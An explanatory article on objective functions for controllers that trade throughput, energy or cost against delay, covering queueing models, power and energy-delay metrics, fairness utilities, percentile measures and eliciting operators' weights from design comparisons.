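# Objective functions that trade resource use against delay in learned controllers

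## Why using more of a resource means waiting longer

An objective function is a formula that scores every possible outcome so that a computer can search for the best one. Some combine in one score how well a system uses its capacity, energy or money and how long people and programs wait for it. Operators of networks, cloud services and AI systems need such formulas because software now makes many of the decisions that set the balance between the two, and that software needs a single number to optimise.

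When someone uploads a large video file while someone else in the house is on a video call, both streams leave through the same modem, which can send only so many bits per second. The upload uses whatever capacity it can get, and the modem stores the data it cannot send yet in a buffer, where the call's data has to wait behind the upload's. *TCP ex Machina* (Winstein and Balakrishnan, 2013) puts the resulting delay for a Skype call at two seconds or more. On a line that sends 10 megabits per second, 2.5 megabytes of buffered data take two seconds to send, and the paper describes modems that hold tens of megabytes.

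The upload still goes well, because someone waiting for a whole file isn't affected if one piece of it spends two seconds in the modem. *Improving Latency with Active Queue Management (AQM) During COVID-19* (Flickinger, Klatsky and colleagues, 2021), a study from the American cable company Comcast, classifies calls, games and web browsing as delay-sensitive, and backups and large downloads as delay-tolerant.

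Three quantities describe what happens in the modem. Throughput is the amount of data or work completed per unit of time. Utilisation is the share of capacity in use, so a 10-megabit line carrying 9 megabits per second runs at 90%. Queueing delay is the time a piece of data spends waiting behind other data. The rest of the total delay is the time needed to send the data and for it to travel the distance. *Working latency* (2021), an article by Comcast's Jason Livingood on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific Internet address registry, reports that the delay on a connection can rise from 15 milliseconds when idle to hundreds of milliseconds, or several seconds, once people use it.

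### A queue with one server

If data reached the modem at perfectly even intervals, the line could run at 100% with an empty queue, because each piece would finish just as the next arrived. Kleinrock (2018) works through this case in *Internet congestion control using the power metric*. Real data arrives in bunches, and a modem that sits idle during a gap cannot save the unused capacity for the next bunch, so queues form long before the line is full.

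The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue. One M stands for random arrivals, the other for random job lengths, and the 1 for a single server, which here is the modem's outgoing line. Write x for the load and μ for the capacity, both in jobs per second, and T for the mean delay from a job's arrival to its completion. An average job takes 1/μ seconds to serve, and

T = 1/(μ − x).

A new job finds an average of N jobs already in the system. Each of those jobs needs 1/μ seconds, as does the new one, so T, the new job's total time in the system, is (N + 1)/μ. Little's law, a general result about queues, states that if jobs arrive at rate x and each stays for T seconds, the average number present is N = xT. Substituting this into the first equation gives μT = xT + 1, so T = 1/(μ − x).

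For a line of 10 megabits per second that carries packets (the small blocks into which computers cut data) of 1,500 bytes, one service time is 1.2 milliseconds, and the delays come out like this:

| Utilisation | Mean delay, in service times | Mean delay on the example line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.4 ms |
| 80% | 5 | 6 ms |
| 90% | 10 | 12 ms |
| 99% | 100 | 120 ms |

Raising the load from 90% to 99% of capacity increases throughput by a tenth but multiplies the mean delay by ten. If x is the load, μ the capacity and T the mean delay, the slope of the delay curve is 1/(μ − x)², which equals T². The delay added by a small increase in load is therefore proportional to the square of the current delay. As the load approaches capacity, the mean delay grows without limit.

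A cloud operator uses the same formula to choose capacity, because customers set the load. If a service is modeled as one large server that receives 90 requests per second, the mean delay is 100 milliseconds with capacity for 100 requests per second. Raising capacity to 110 cuts the delay to 50 milliseconds, and raising it to 180 cuts it to about 11. The first 10 requests per second of added capacity therefore reduce the delay more than the next 70 do.

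The model relies on assumptions that few real systems fully meet. Jobs must arrive at a constant average rate, independently of one another and of the queue's length; otherwise an arriving job does not find a typical queue. Job lengths must follow an exponential distribution, so that a job already in service still needs 1/μ seconds on average, however long it has been running. The model also assumes that jobs are served in order of arrival, the buffer never overflows, and the load stays below capacity.

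Job lengths are where computing systems depart furthest from the model. Harchol-Balter and Scully, in *The most common queueing theory questions asked by computer systems practitioners*, answer a complaint they often hear from industry, that utilisation is low and delays are high all the same. They use Kingman's approximation for a single queue:

mean queueing delay ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (C_S² + C_A²)/2 × mean service time,

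where ρ = x/μ is the utilisation, and C_S² and C_A² measure how much job lengths and the gaps between arrivals vary (the variance divided by the square of the mean). Both equal 1 in the M/M/1 queue. For jobs on Borg, Google's system for running work across its machines, they cite a C_S² of 23,000, with the largest 1% of jobs making up 99% of the work. Put that figure into the formula with random arrivals and a utilisation of only 20%, and the mean wait is nearly 2,900 times the length of an average job. Borg is not a single first-come queue, so the number is no forecast for Google, but it disposes of the idea that a mostly idle machine must be a quick one.

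Bursts of arrivals also make queues longer. In *Wide-Area Traffic*, Paxson and Floyd (1995) examined recorded Internet traffic and found that people start sessions, such as remote logins and file transfers, much as the random model assumes. But the packets within remote-login sessions came in far heavier bursts than the model predicts.

The assumption that arrivals ignore the queue can also fail in a way that shortens delays. In a closed system, a new job arrives only after an earlier one has finished. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open versus closed*, found vast differences in behaviour between closed systems and open ones, where jobs arrive regardless. According to Harchol-Balter and Scully, delays are generally much smaller in closed systems at the same utilisation, because the number of jobs that can pile up is limited. An upload behaves somewhat like a closed system,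 since the sender waits for acknowledgements before sending more. The M/M/1 figures are therefore a poor guide to the exact delay on a particular line. They are a better guide to how delay rises with utilisation, because Kingman's approximation contains the same factor of 1/(1 − ρ) whatever the variability, and the wait vanishes only when arrivals and service times are perfectly regular.

### The Pareto frontier

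Some delay brings no gain in throughput. In 2020 Comcast had two variants of one home gateway in service, identical except that only one ran active queue management on outgoing traffic. This software watches the queue and, before the buffer fills, drops or marks a few packets to signal senders to slow down. Flickinger and colleagues report that average delay under load was roughly 250 milliseconds without it and mostly 15 to 30 milliseconds with it, and that it did not reduce overall throughput. Comcast was reporting on its own equipment, but the comparison covers millions of devices and the difference is very large.

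The Pareto frontier, a term from economics, is the set of outcomes in which neither resource use nor delay can be improved without worsening the other. The slower gateway was well short of its frontier. Other kinds of engineering change the frontier itself, making shorter delays possible at the same resource use. Harchol-Balter and Scully give a formula which shows that if five separate M/M/1 queues, each with its own server, merge into one line that feeds all five servers, the jobs that have to wait will wait a fifth as long at the same utilisation. Serving short jobs first also lowers the mean delay, though they note that practitioners avoid it because they worry about the effect on long jobs.

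Livingood (2026) comes close to concluding that the trade-off was a mistake all along. His *ISP Dual Queue Networking Deployment Observations*, a working draft submitted to the Internet's main standards body, describes a second, low-delay queue that Comcast had brought to more than ten million homes by January 2026. On lines with an idle delay of 13 to 17 milliseconds, the 99th percentile of downstream delay under load fell from about 65 milliseconds to about 33 with active queue management, and to about 18 with the new queue. Livingood takes this as proof that a network can have high throughput and low delay together.

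He is right about the avoidable part of the delay. But the new queue stays short because the demanding applications that use it agree to cut their sending rate quickly whenever the network signals congestion, so they still give up some sending rate to reduce delay, though less than before. The gain also depends on where the congestion is. *Extending Low Latency Service Across the Internet* (2026) describes testing this kind of queue on the receiver's access link with the congestion elsewhere on the path. When the bottleneck was at the sender's end, the emulated video calls fell below an acceptable standard for most of the run.

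Once a system is on its frontier, engineering alone cannot determine which point on it to choose. Kleinrock marks two points on a typical delay curve, one with high throughput and high delay and the other with low throughput and low delay, and asks which is better. The example line offers the same choice. At 50% utilisation it carries 5 megabits per second with a mean delay of 2.4 milliseconds, and at 90% it carries 9 megabits per second with a mean delay of 12 milliseconds. More careful measurement would make the trade-off more precise (4 extra megabits per second for 9.6 extra milliseconds) without showing whether to accept it. A household that runs backups overnight should accept it, and a household of competitive gamers might refuse. Kleinrock chooses using a formula called power, throughput divided by delay, but adopting that formula is itself a judgement about how much delay matters.

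### Controllers and reinforcement learning

A controller, rather than a person, usually applies such a judgement. A controller is a program that repeatedly observes a system and sets something, such as a sending rate or a number of servers. The best-known example is congestion control, the rules by which computers decide how fast to send data over a shared network. Most computers follow the rules in TCP, the Transmission Control Protocol, and for decades engineers wrote those rules directly. One rule, for instance, is to send more slowly if a packet goes missing. Winstein and Balakrishnan remark that nobody knows in general what goal these rules achieve when connections start and stop over time.

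Remy is a program that searches in simulation for rules that score well on an objective function. The designer supplies that function and a description of the expected networks and traffic. Remy generates one candidate rule after another, and without a score it would have no basis for keeping any of them. The finished controller is a long list of rules that turn a few running measurements, such as the latest round-trip time divided by the shortest so far, into a change in how the computer sends data.

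Reinforcement learning is another way to turn an objective into a controller, by trial and error. Suppose a program on the uploading computer adjusts the sending rate ten times a second. Its recent measurements (the current rate, the latest round-trip times, any losses) make up the state. Each adjustment, say 5% up or down, is an action. After each action, the program computes a reward, a number that is higher when more data got through and lower when the delay was longer. The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action. Today it is usually a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers.

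Training starts with a policy that acts roughly at random. The training software runs the policy, usually in a simulator, and records the states, actions and rewards. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions with better-than-expected results more likely, and repeats the process with the new policy. Training aims to maximise the total reward over a period of time, because some effects of an action are delayed. Raising the sending rate improves throughput at once, but the queue that builds up adds delay several steps later, so training on the next reward alone would favour sending faster nearly every time.

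The designers supply the reward, but no one tells the program the right sending rate. A consideration that never affects the reward has no influence on what the policy learns.

### What the operator wants, what the formula scores and what the controller does

The operator's wishes, the formula and the controller's behaviour can differ, and it matters where they do. People who discuss these systems often treat all three as one thing.

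The family in the shared house wants a call they can follow and an upload that finishes this evening. A computer can optimise for this only once someone has expressed it in measurable quantities. The traditional quantity was "speed", meaning peak throughput. Ray, Sharma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Characterizing the Impact of Active Queue Management on Speed Test Measurements* that this measure misses how responsive a connection is under load, which is what a call depends on. When they ran competing traffic through a laboratory router during a speed test, delay rose significantly. A controller judged only on peak throughput could therefore score well while the family's call froze.

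An objective that includes delay must still define how much delay is acceptable and which statistic to use. *Extending Low Latency Service Across the Internet* counts an interval of a video call as bad if the round trip takes more than 150 milliseconds or the data rate falls below 90% of its target. APNIC reproduces one firm's estimates of the longest round trip each service can tolerate: 220 milliseconds for Zoom, 130 for Google Meet, and 340 for WebEx. A steady round trip of 200 milliseconds would fail the 150-millisecond test but be fine for Zoom. The choice of statistic matters as much. In the same article, Livingood describes a connection whose median delay of 200 milliseconds is within Zoom's limit, but one measurement in a hundred reaches 750, which people on the call would notice. These are all reasonable definitions of a working call, but they would lead to different controllers.

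A learned controller can also fail to achieve the trade-off its objective function specifies, because it measures only part of the system, training can stop at a mediocre policy, and the real network may not resemble the simulated one. In simulation, Remy's best controllers outperformed the hand-written schemes on the kinds of network their designers had specified, but did worse the more a network differed from those specifications.

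Better measurements or more training may fix a controller that scores badly by its own formula. But if the controller scores well and calls still freeze, the formula is wrong, and more training will not help. An engineer who looks only at the score will think the controller is working.

The two-second delay on the Skype call came about because TCP's rules were based on the assumption that even a full buffer would cause only a tolerable delay. Winstein and Balakrishnan think this may have been true in 1989. Nobody wanted the long delay, and no stated formula scored it highly, since TCP's rules had no explicit goal.

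## Formulas that combine resource use and delay

Any formula that scores throughput and delay together determines how much throughput a controller should give up to shorten the delay by one unit. The common formulas differ mostly in how this amount changes from one operating point to another.

A single-server queue is enough to compare the formulas. With its capacity μ set to 1, the load x is also the utilisation, and the unit of time is the service time of an average job. The mean delay T is then 1/(1 − x). The delay curve has a slope of T², so shortening the delay lowers throughput by 1/T² per unit of delay saved. This loss is 0.01 at 90% utilisation, where T is 10, and 0.25 at 50%, where T is 2, so reducing delay takes less throughput from a busier queue. Under each formula, the best load is the one at which the exchange rate equals 1/T².

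### The weighted sum

Subtracting a multiple of the delay from the throughput gives the plainest objective,

x − wT.

A controller that maximises x − wT, where x is throughput and T is delay, should give up w units of throughput for each unit of delay saved, whether the delay is 2 or 200. For a queue with T = 1/(1 − x), the optimum is where w = 1/T², so T = 1/√w. With w = 0.01, the controller runs the queue at x = 0.9 and T = 10. Setting w four times too high only halves the delay.

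If the weight w on delay is large enough, the controller gets its best score by sending nothing. On an empty line of capacity μ, the first traffic adds delay at a rate of 1/μ² per unit of throughput, so when w is μ² or more, sending any traffic lowers the score.

### Logarithms and the power ratio

The logarithmic form is

log x − δ log T.

A logarithm turns equal percentage changes into equal steps, so going from 1 to 2 megabits per second adds as much to the score as going from 50 to 100. The delay weight δ is therefore a percentage rate: a 1% shorter delay is worth about δ% of throughput. In absolute units the exchange rate is δx/T, which rises with throughput and falls with delay. Setting it equal to 1/T² gives δx = 1/T = μ − x, and so

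x = μ/(1 + δ).

With μ = 1, three weights produce these results:

| δ | Utilisation | Mean delay, in service times | Average jobs in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 11 | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Kleinrock's power, x/T, is the middle row. Its logarithm, log x − log T, is highest at the same load. On the example line of 10 megabits per second, power is higher at 5 megabits per second with 2.4 milliseconds of delay than at 9 with 12. At the busier point, the exchange rate x/T is 0.75 megabits per second for each millisecond, but removing a millisecond of delay requires giving up only about 0.08 megabits per second, so the controller should slow down. The two rates are equal at exactly 5 megabits per second.

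Kleinrock credits power, the ratio of throughput to delay, to Giessler and colleagues, who introduced it in 1978. He argues for it from a queue with perfectly regular arrivals and service times, where the best operating point is clearly one job in service and none waiting. He phrases this rule as "Keep the pipe just full, but no fuller". When arrivals are random, maximising power still puts exactly one job in the system on average, whatever the distribution of job lengths.

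That result is elegant, but it gives an operator little reason to adopt δ = 1. Every positive δ leads to the same full load in the perfectly regular system, so agreement with common sense there doesn't favour any one value. Kleinrock allows for other preferences with a generalised power, x^r/T, where r is above 1 for people who care more about throughput and below 1 for those who care less. Maximising it is equivalent to maximising the logarithmic form with δ = 1/r. In the M/M/1 queue, the optimum holds r jobs on average, so an operator content with 90% utilisation would choose r = 9.

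Keeping one job in the system can also mean keeping the server very idle. For random arrivals, Kleinrock gives the load that maximises power as

ρ = 1/(1 + √((1 + C²)/2)),

where C² is the variability of job lengths. It comes to 59% if all jobs have equal length and 50% in the M/M/1 queue. With the C² of 23,000 reported for Google's Borg, a single first-come queue should run at less than 1% of capacity. Few owners of an expensive machine would accept that, even though the arithmetic is right.

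### One choice on this line, two on a faster one

The weighted sum with w = 0.01 and the logarithmic form with δ = 1/9 both choose x = 0.9 and T = 10. They agree because δx/T happens to equal w at that point. Someone who watched the two controllers only on this line could not tell which formula each was maximising.

If the capacity doubles to μ = 2, the controller with the weighted sum keeps T at 10 and raises the load to 1.9, which is 95% utilisation. All the added capacity goes to throughput. The controller with the logarithmic form keeps utilisation at 90%, so the load rises to 1.8 and the delay falls to 5. An operator could want either result. A household that bought a faster line because its calls stuttered would want the shorter delay, but a company that only runs backups would have no use for it.

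The two formulas differ more on a slower line. With a tenth of the original capacity, μ² is 0.01, the same as w, so sending no traffic is optimal under the weighted sum. Under the logarithmic form, 90% utilisation is still optimal, though the delay is ten times longer.

The right weight also depends on the units. On the 10-megabit line, w = 0.01 is equivalent to a penalty of about 0.083 megabits per second for each millisecond of delay. If a software update starts reporting delay in seconds and nobody changes the 0.083, the penalty becomes a thousand times too small, and the optimal mean delay rises from 12 milliseconds to about 380. If the update instead starts reporting throughput in gigabits per second, the penalty becomes a thousand times too large, and the controller should send nothing. Neither update affects the logarithmic form, because the logarithm of 1,000T is log T plus a constant,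 and adding a constant to every outcome's score does not change their ranking.

The logarithmic form is attractive for a controller that has to work on networks of very different speeds, because it compares percentage changes in throughput and delay. But the engineer who chooses it has still decided that a 1% cut in delay is worth the same percentage of throughput on every network, including those where the delay is already too short for anyone to notice.

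### The energy-delay product

Chip designers arrived at the same kind of formula, with energy in place of throughput. Gonzalez (1997), in *Low-Power Processor Design*, explains why they could not simply minimise power. Power is the rate of energy use, so a designer can lower it by running the clock more slowly. Energy per operation is a better measure, because an operation that takes twice as long at half the power uses the same energy. But lowering the supply voltage reduces energy per operation and also slows the circuit, so the chips that use the least energy per operation are often very slow.

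The energy-delay product is the energy of an operation, E, multiplied by the time it takes, D, and a lower product is better. Gonzalez and Horowitz (1996), in *Energy dissipation in general purpose microprocessors*, used it to compare processors because they showed that a processor's energy use depends on its performance. According to Gonzalez, it stops a designer from sacrificing a lot of speed for a small saving in energy, or using a lot more energy for a small gain in speed.

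The general version is E·Dⁿ. Its logarithm, log E + n log D, shows that n weights delay as δ does. Zyuban and Strenski (2002), in *Unified Methodology for Resolving Power-Performance Tradeoffs at the Microarchitectural and Circuit Levels*, interpret the exponent as the percentage of extra energy a designer should accept for 1% more speed. With n = 2, the last 1% cut from a circuit's delay takes 2% more energy.

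In a 2000 article, Brooks, Bose and colleagues at IBM recommended setting the exponent n by market, with plain energy (n = 0) for portable devices, the energy-delay product (n = 1) for workstations, and n = 2 for the fastest servers. They rated ten commercial processors on the equivalent measures and found that the exponent could change the conclusion about efficiency considerably. On integer programs, the new 1-gigahertz chips from Intel and AMD rated best with n = 2, which the article calls the fairest measure for high-end chips. For a 333-megahertz mobile Celeron, it prefers n = 0. The ratings rely on the makers' maximum-power figures, which the makers did not all calculate the same way. Even with perfect figures, the ratings could not show which exponent is right, because that depends on what a class of buyers wants, which must be known beforehand.

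A second argument for n = 2 comes from physics. In an idealised circuit, energy is proportional to the square of the supply voltage V and delay is inversely proportional to V, so E·Dⁿ varies as V to the power 2 − n. Lowering the voltage therefore always improves the score when n = 1, and raising it always does when n = 3. When n = 2 the voltage has no effect, so an engineer can fairly compare two designs that run at different voltages. In *ET^2*, Martin, Nyströem and Penzes prove that under these assumptions a design with the best E·D² also has the best combination of energy and delay.

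E·D² is the same at every voltage setting of an idealised chip. This makes it useful for comparing designs, but it gives a controller no basis for choosing a voltage. The controller's objective needs an exponent on delay that reflects how much its owner cares about time.

Real circuits follow the idealisation only roughly. Gonzalez justified n = 1 by assuming that designers can trade energy against speed almost linearly. In his simulation of a simple gate, the energy-delay product stayed within a factor of two as the voltage ranged from 1.5 to 6 times the transistor's threshold. Close to the threshold, lowering the voltage increased the delay steeply and saved little energy. Zyuban and Strenski found that energy grew faster than the square of the voltage in newer circuits.

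Zyuban and Strenski also point out that a designer can make a circuit faster with larger transistors or a higher voltage, and should use whichever takes less energy for the same gain in speed. Their paper thus corrects a common belief that the lowest power comes from building the fastest possible circuit and then turning down the voltage until it is only just fast enough. Suppose 1% more speed takes 4% more energy through the transistors and 2% through the voltage. Then smaller transistors and a higher voltage will give the same speed for less energy. Zyuban and Strenski put the saving in one such example at close to 10% of the power.

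### Totals and parts

Percentages depend on the total they are calculated from, which causes trouble when a program has several parts. *Metrics for Energy-Aware Software Optimisation* (Roberts, Wright and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. A procedure uses 10 joules and takes 10 seconds, so its energy-delay product is 100. A programmer changes it to use 11 joules and take 9 seconds, and keeps the change because the product falls to 99. The program then saves its results to disk, which uses another 5 joules and takes 10 seconds. The product for the whole run is 15 × 20 = 300 with the old procedure and 16 × 19 = 304 with the new one, so the same change, which adds one joule and saves one second, now makes the product worse.

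The result reverses because, under the energy-delay product, saving one second offsets using E/D extra joules. That ratio is 1 joule per second for the procedure alone but only 0.75 for the whole run, which includes a slow disk operation that uses little power. Using one extra joule to save one second therefore raises the product once the disk operation is counted.

Roberts and colleagues conclude that software engineers should give up the E·Dⁿ family. They also object that it sets no limit on energy or time, so a program that uses a hundred times the energy counts as an improvement if it finishes in less than a hundredth of the time. A weighted sum of energy and time applies the same exchange rate between joules and seconds everywhere, so a trade that is good in one place can't be bad in another. Engineers can also add up the sums for the parts to get the sum for the whole.

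The argument is convincing for programmers who tune one procedure at a time, but a designer who can see the whole system can instead give each part its own exponent. Zyuban and Strenski describe a processor stage where latches, the circuits that hold data between steps, account for 20% of the delay and 60% of the energy, and the logic accounts for the rest. For the whole stage to have an exponent of 2, the exponent must be 4 for the logic and 0.67 for the latches. Making the logic 1% faster then shortens the total delay by 0.8% and adds 1.6% to the total energy. Making the latches 1% faster shortens the total delay by 0.2% and adds 0.4% to the total energy. Both changes add 2% to the energy for each 1% reduction in delay. Calculating the right exponents requires knowing each part's share of the total delay and energy.

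### Buying capacity

A sum is the natural form when both terms are amounts of money. Take an operator who rents capacity μ for a service that receives x requests per second. Each unit of capacity costs c. By Little's law xT requests are in the system on average, and each costs h for every second it spends there. The total cost per second is

cμ + hx/(μ − x).

The last unit of capacity should save as much in waiting as it costs, so c = hx/(μ − x)², which gives

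μ = x + √(hx/c).

The optimal capacity equals the load plus a reserve that grows with the square root of the load. At 100 requests per second and h/c = 1, the reserve is 10, capacity is 110, and the mean delay is 100 milliseconds. If the penalty for waiting quadruples, the reserve doubles to 20, capacity rises to 120, and the mean delay halves to 50 milliseconds.

The square root also makes the rule less sensitive to errors in h/c, which helps when an operator has to guess the value of a customer's time. An operator who believes that h/c is 4 when it is really 1 will buy 120 units and bear a total cost of 125, in units of c, which is 4% above the minimum of 120. The opposite error leads to a cost of 150, which is 7% above the minimum of 140.

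A larger service needs a smaller reserve relative to its load. At 10,000 requests per second and h/c = 1, the reserve is 100, so the service runs at 99% utilisation with a mean delay of 10 milliseconds. Keeping utilisation at the 91% that suited the smaller service would mean renting 11,000 units. This would cut the mean delay to 1 millisecond, but the total cost would be about 8% above the minimum.

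The logarithmic form keeps utilisation constant as load changes. Minimising log μ + δ log T at a fixed load x gives a capacity of μ = x/(1 − δ), so a δ of 1/11 leads to 91% utilisation at any scale. At δ = 1 the formula has no optimum, because the cost of capacity times the mean delay is then cμ/(μ − x), which keeps falling as the operator buys more capacity. The energy-delay product also has no optimum in this queue if energy use grows in proportion to capacity. Roberts and colleagues report that researchers have used it extensively to judge how clouds allocate resources.

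The square-root rule in this form assumes one server whose speed the operator can increase. Adding machines shortens the queue but not the time one machine needs to process a request, so it will not by itself reduce a real service's delays to a millisecond. The rule also assumes that the average load is known and steady. An operator who must estimate tomorrow's load also needs spare capacity in case the load is higher than expected.

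### Several users

A formula for one user does not determine how several users should share a line. The usual way to score a division of throughput is alpha-fair utility, which Winstein and Balakrishnan build into their objective. A user with throughput x gets the score

U_α(x) = x^(1 − α)/(1 − α),

with log x taking its place at α = 1, where the fraction would divide by zero. Adding up the users' scores gives the score of the whole division. Another unit of throughput is worth x^(−α) to a user who already has x, so a higher α favours users who have little. If Anna gets 8 megabits per second and Ben gets 2, a small gain for Ben justifies a loss to Anna that is 4^α times as large. That is an equal loss at α = 0, 4 times the gain at α = 1, and 16 times at α = 2.

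If users compete for a single line on equal terms, any α above zero gives them equal shares. The value of α matters when some users need more capacity than others to get the same rate. Suppose two lines of 10 megabits per second are connected in series. A long connection crosses both, and each line also carries one short connection. Every megabit for the long connection takes a megabit from each of the short ones.

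| α | Long connection | Each short connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 15.9 |
| infinity | 5 | 5 | 15 |

At α = 0, only the sum of the shares matters, and the long connection gets nothing. Setting α = 1 gives proportional fairness: as Winstein and Balakrishnan describe it, halving one user's share improves the total score if another's more than doubles. At α = 2, the score for a share x is −1/x. Since 1/x is proportional to the time needed to transfer a file of fixed size, maximising the total score minimises the total transfer time. As α goes to infinity, the smallest share dominates the total score, so the optimum makes that share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. This is called max-min fairness.

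Winstein and Balakrishnan cite work by Kelly and others showing that hand-written TCP approximately maximises the α = 2 score over the long run, provided that link speeds are fixed and packets are lost only because of congestion. Analysts inferred this objective from TCP's rules after the rules were written, and it contains no term for queueing delay.

To add one, Winstein and Balakrishnan apply the same function to each connection's average delay, and score the connection as

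U_α(x) − δ·U_β(T).

The exchange rate between resource use and delay is δx^α/T^β. Setting both exponents to 0 gives the weighted sum, and setting both to 1 gives the logarithmic form. An engineer can also choose exponents between 0 and 1 to get a formula between the two.

β is described as setting the balance between fairness and efficiency for delay, as α does for throughput, but the minus sign before the delay term reverses its effect. With β = 1, two users with delays of 10 and 190 milliseconds score better than two with 100 each, because each extra millisecond adds less to the logarithmic penalty as delay grows. Spreading delay evenly requires a negative β. At β = −1, the penalty grows with the square of the delay, so equal delays score better. The choice matters mostly when the controller can give some traffic priority, and little when everyone waits in the same first-come queue.

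Multiplying the users' scores is another way to protect the weakest users. In *Fairness in Network Optimal Flow Control*, Mazumdar, Mason and Douligeris (1991) define each user's power as their throughput divided by their delay, and maximise the product of these powers. Earlier researchers had found that maximising the power of the network as a whole could be unfair. Maximising the product prevents the most extreme unfairness, because the product is zero if any user gets no throughput. Its logarithm is the sum of the users' logarithmic scores with δ = 1.

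For networks of M/M/1 queues, Mazumdar and colleagues prove that exactly one set of throughputs maximises the product of users' powers, and that it is Pareto-optimal and satisfies John Nash's conditions for a fair bargain. One of these conditions is that rescaling a user's measure of performance must not change the outcome, much as changing units does not affect which option is best under the logarithmic form. Users must cooperate, because the outcome is Pareto-inefficient if each maximises only its own power. Nash's conditions determine how to divide the achievable performance among users, but they do not determine the choice of δ = 1, which comes from using power to measure each user's performance.

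All these formulas assume that all users want the same things in the same proportions. Winstein and Balakrishnan stress that their objective is a design target and does not precisely represent what users want. A video call may gain nothing from more throughput once it has enough, but log x keeps rising as throughput x increases.

### Which delay to count

The symbol T can stand for several different measurements, and some formulas are far more sensitive to the choice than others. A designer might count only the time a job spends in the queue, reasoning that no controller can shorten the rest. On a given line, this does not change the optimal load under the weighted sum, because the rest is constant, but it can change it substantially under the logarithmic form. With queueing delay alone, the logarithmic form's optimal load in the M/M/1 queue is (1 − δ)μ instead of μ/(1 + δ). At δ = 1/9 the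 difference is slight, 89% of capacity against 90%. At δ = 1 the optimal load drops from 50% to zero, because the ratio of throughput to queueing delay is highest as the load approaches zero.

The round-trip delay that Winstein and Balakrishnan measure includes travel time, which makes a controller accept a longer queue. Suppose a connection on the 10-megabit line reaches a server with a round-trip travel time of 120 milliseconds. A controller that maximises throughput divided by total delay will run the line at 91% of capacity, instead of the 50% it would choose if it counted only time at the modem, and packets will spend 13 milliseconds at the modem instead of 2.4. The added wait is a small percentage of the total delay, and the logarithmic form responds only to percentage changes. A household's queue would then depend on how far away its servers are, although each extra millisecond at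 the modem degrades a call on the same line equally.

Designers must also choose between measuring the average delay and the delay of the slowest jobs. In an M/M/1 queue that serves jobs in order of arrival, the share of jobs that take longer than t is e^(−t/T), where T is the mean. Setting that share to 1% gives t = T × ln 100, so the 99th percentile is about 4.6 times the mean. On the example line at 90% utilisation, the mean is 12 milliseconds and the 99th percentile is about 55.

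As long as the 99th percentile of delay is 4.6 times the mean, the logarithmic form leads to the same load with either measure, because the factor of 4.6 only adds a constant. In the weighted sum, the factor has the same effect as multiplying the weight by 4.6. With w = 0.01, replacing the mean with the 99th percentile without changing w lowers the optimal mean delay from 10 to 4.7 and utilisation from 90% to 79%.

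Many systems have no such fixed ratio, so the mean and the 99th percentile can rank the same options in opposite orders. Suppose one scheduling method completes 98 of every 100 requests in 10 milliseconds and the other two in 1,000 milliseconds, while another method completes every request in 50 milliseconds. The first method has a lower mean (about 30 milliseconds, compared with 50) but a higher 99th percentile (1,000 milliseconds, compared with 50).

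The mean is the right measure if every second of waiting does the same harm, no matter who waits or for how long. The price h in the capacity calculation relies on this assumption. The mean is a poor measure for phone calls, where a few long gaps do more harm than many short ones. The 99th percentile captures those gaps but doesn't measure how long the slowest 1% of requests take. If 0.9% of requests take a minute, the percentile may not change, so a controller could improve its score by neglecting just under 1% of requests to speed up the rest.

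How rare slow cases are also depends on what the designer counts as one case, such as a single request or a whole page load. If a web page needs 100 separate requests, and each has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the 99th-percentile delay, 63% of page loads will have to wait for at least one slow request.

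## Choosing the weights, or setting limits instead

In the weighted sum x − wT, where x is throughput and T is delay, the weight w is how many megabits per second an operator would give up to reduce delay by one millisecond. Few operators could name that number. Throughput and delay are measured in different units, so there is no neutral value to start from.

An operator also cannot tell a weight's effect from its value alone. In the single-server queue, a short formula gives the effect, but in a real network the operator sees it only after a solver has computed the best design for that weight or a controller has trained for hours.

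Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) write in *Comparative Synthesis* that architects of wide-area networks usually set the weights, look at the design the solver returns, adjust the weights and try again. Tuning one weight may take only a few rounds, but four weights with five plausible values each make 625 combinations. Engineers also often pick an objective because a solver can handle it, whether or not it expresses what they want.

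One weight may not be enough even for throughput and latency, the usual networking word for delay. The running example in *Comparative Synthesis* is an architect who cares less about extra throughput above 350 units and more about latency above 28:

2 × throughput − 9 × latency − max(throughput − 350, 0) − 10 × max(latency − 28, 0).

Each "max" term is zero below its threshold. This architect would give up 4.5 units of throughput for one unit of latency below both thresholds, and 19 units above both. She would have to supply six numbers to write the formula.

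### Learning the objective from comparisons

The same architect may find it easy to choose between two finished designs. Wang and colleagues built a program, Net10Q, that asks for roughly ten such choices and uses the answers to narrow down what she wants.

Net10Q starts from a template like the formula above, with the numbers left blank. It fills in the blanks at random about a thousand times and computes the best design for each resulting objective. It can then ask the architect whether a new design beats the best one so far, or which of two other designs is better. It chooses the question that guarantees eliminating the most candidate designs, whichever answer the architect gives. After each answer, it discards every objective that ranks the two designs the other way. When the questions run out, it returns the best design the architect has confirmed.

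In one example run, a simulated architect answered according to the formula with the 350 and 28 thresholds. The first design had a throughput of 205.2 and a latency of 10.3, and equalled or beat 33% of the possible designs. After seven questions, Net10Q recommended a design with a throughput of 392.9 and a latency of 25.3, which equalled or beat 98%. The sixth question had included a slightly better design, with a throughput of 405.4 and a latency of 26.5, which scores 516.9 on the architect's formula against 515.2 for the recommendation. Net10Q did not recommend it because only the first kind of question updates the best design so far. A further question could have recovered the difference, which is a third of one percent.

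How fast the method works depends on the problem. Wang and colleagues prove that after n questions, the recommended design in the median run equals or beats at least a share 2^(−1/(n+1)) of all designs, which is 94% for ten questions. An architect could expect the same result from picking the best of eleven random designs, and the proof shows that the method does no better in the worst case. The method is faster if there are only two measures, any blend of two feasible designs is also feasible, and the architect's preferences show diminishing returns. The candidates then line up from lowest latency to highest throughput, and she always prefers designs nearer her favourite, so one comparison between two neighbours in the middle eliminates about half of them.

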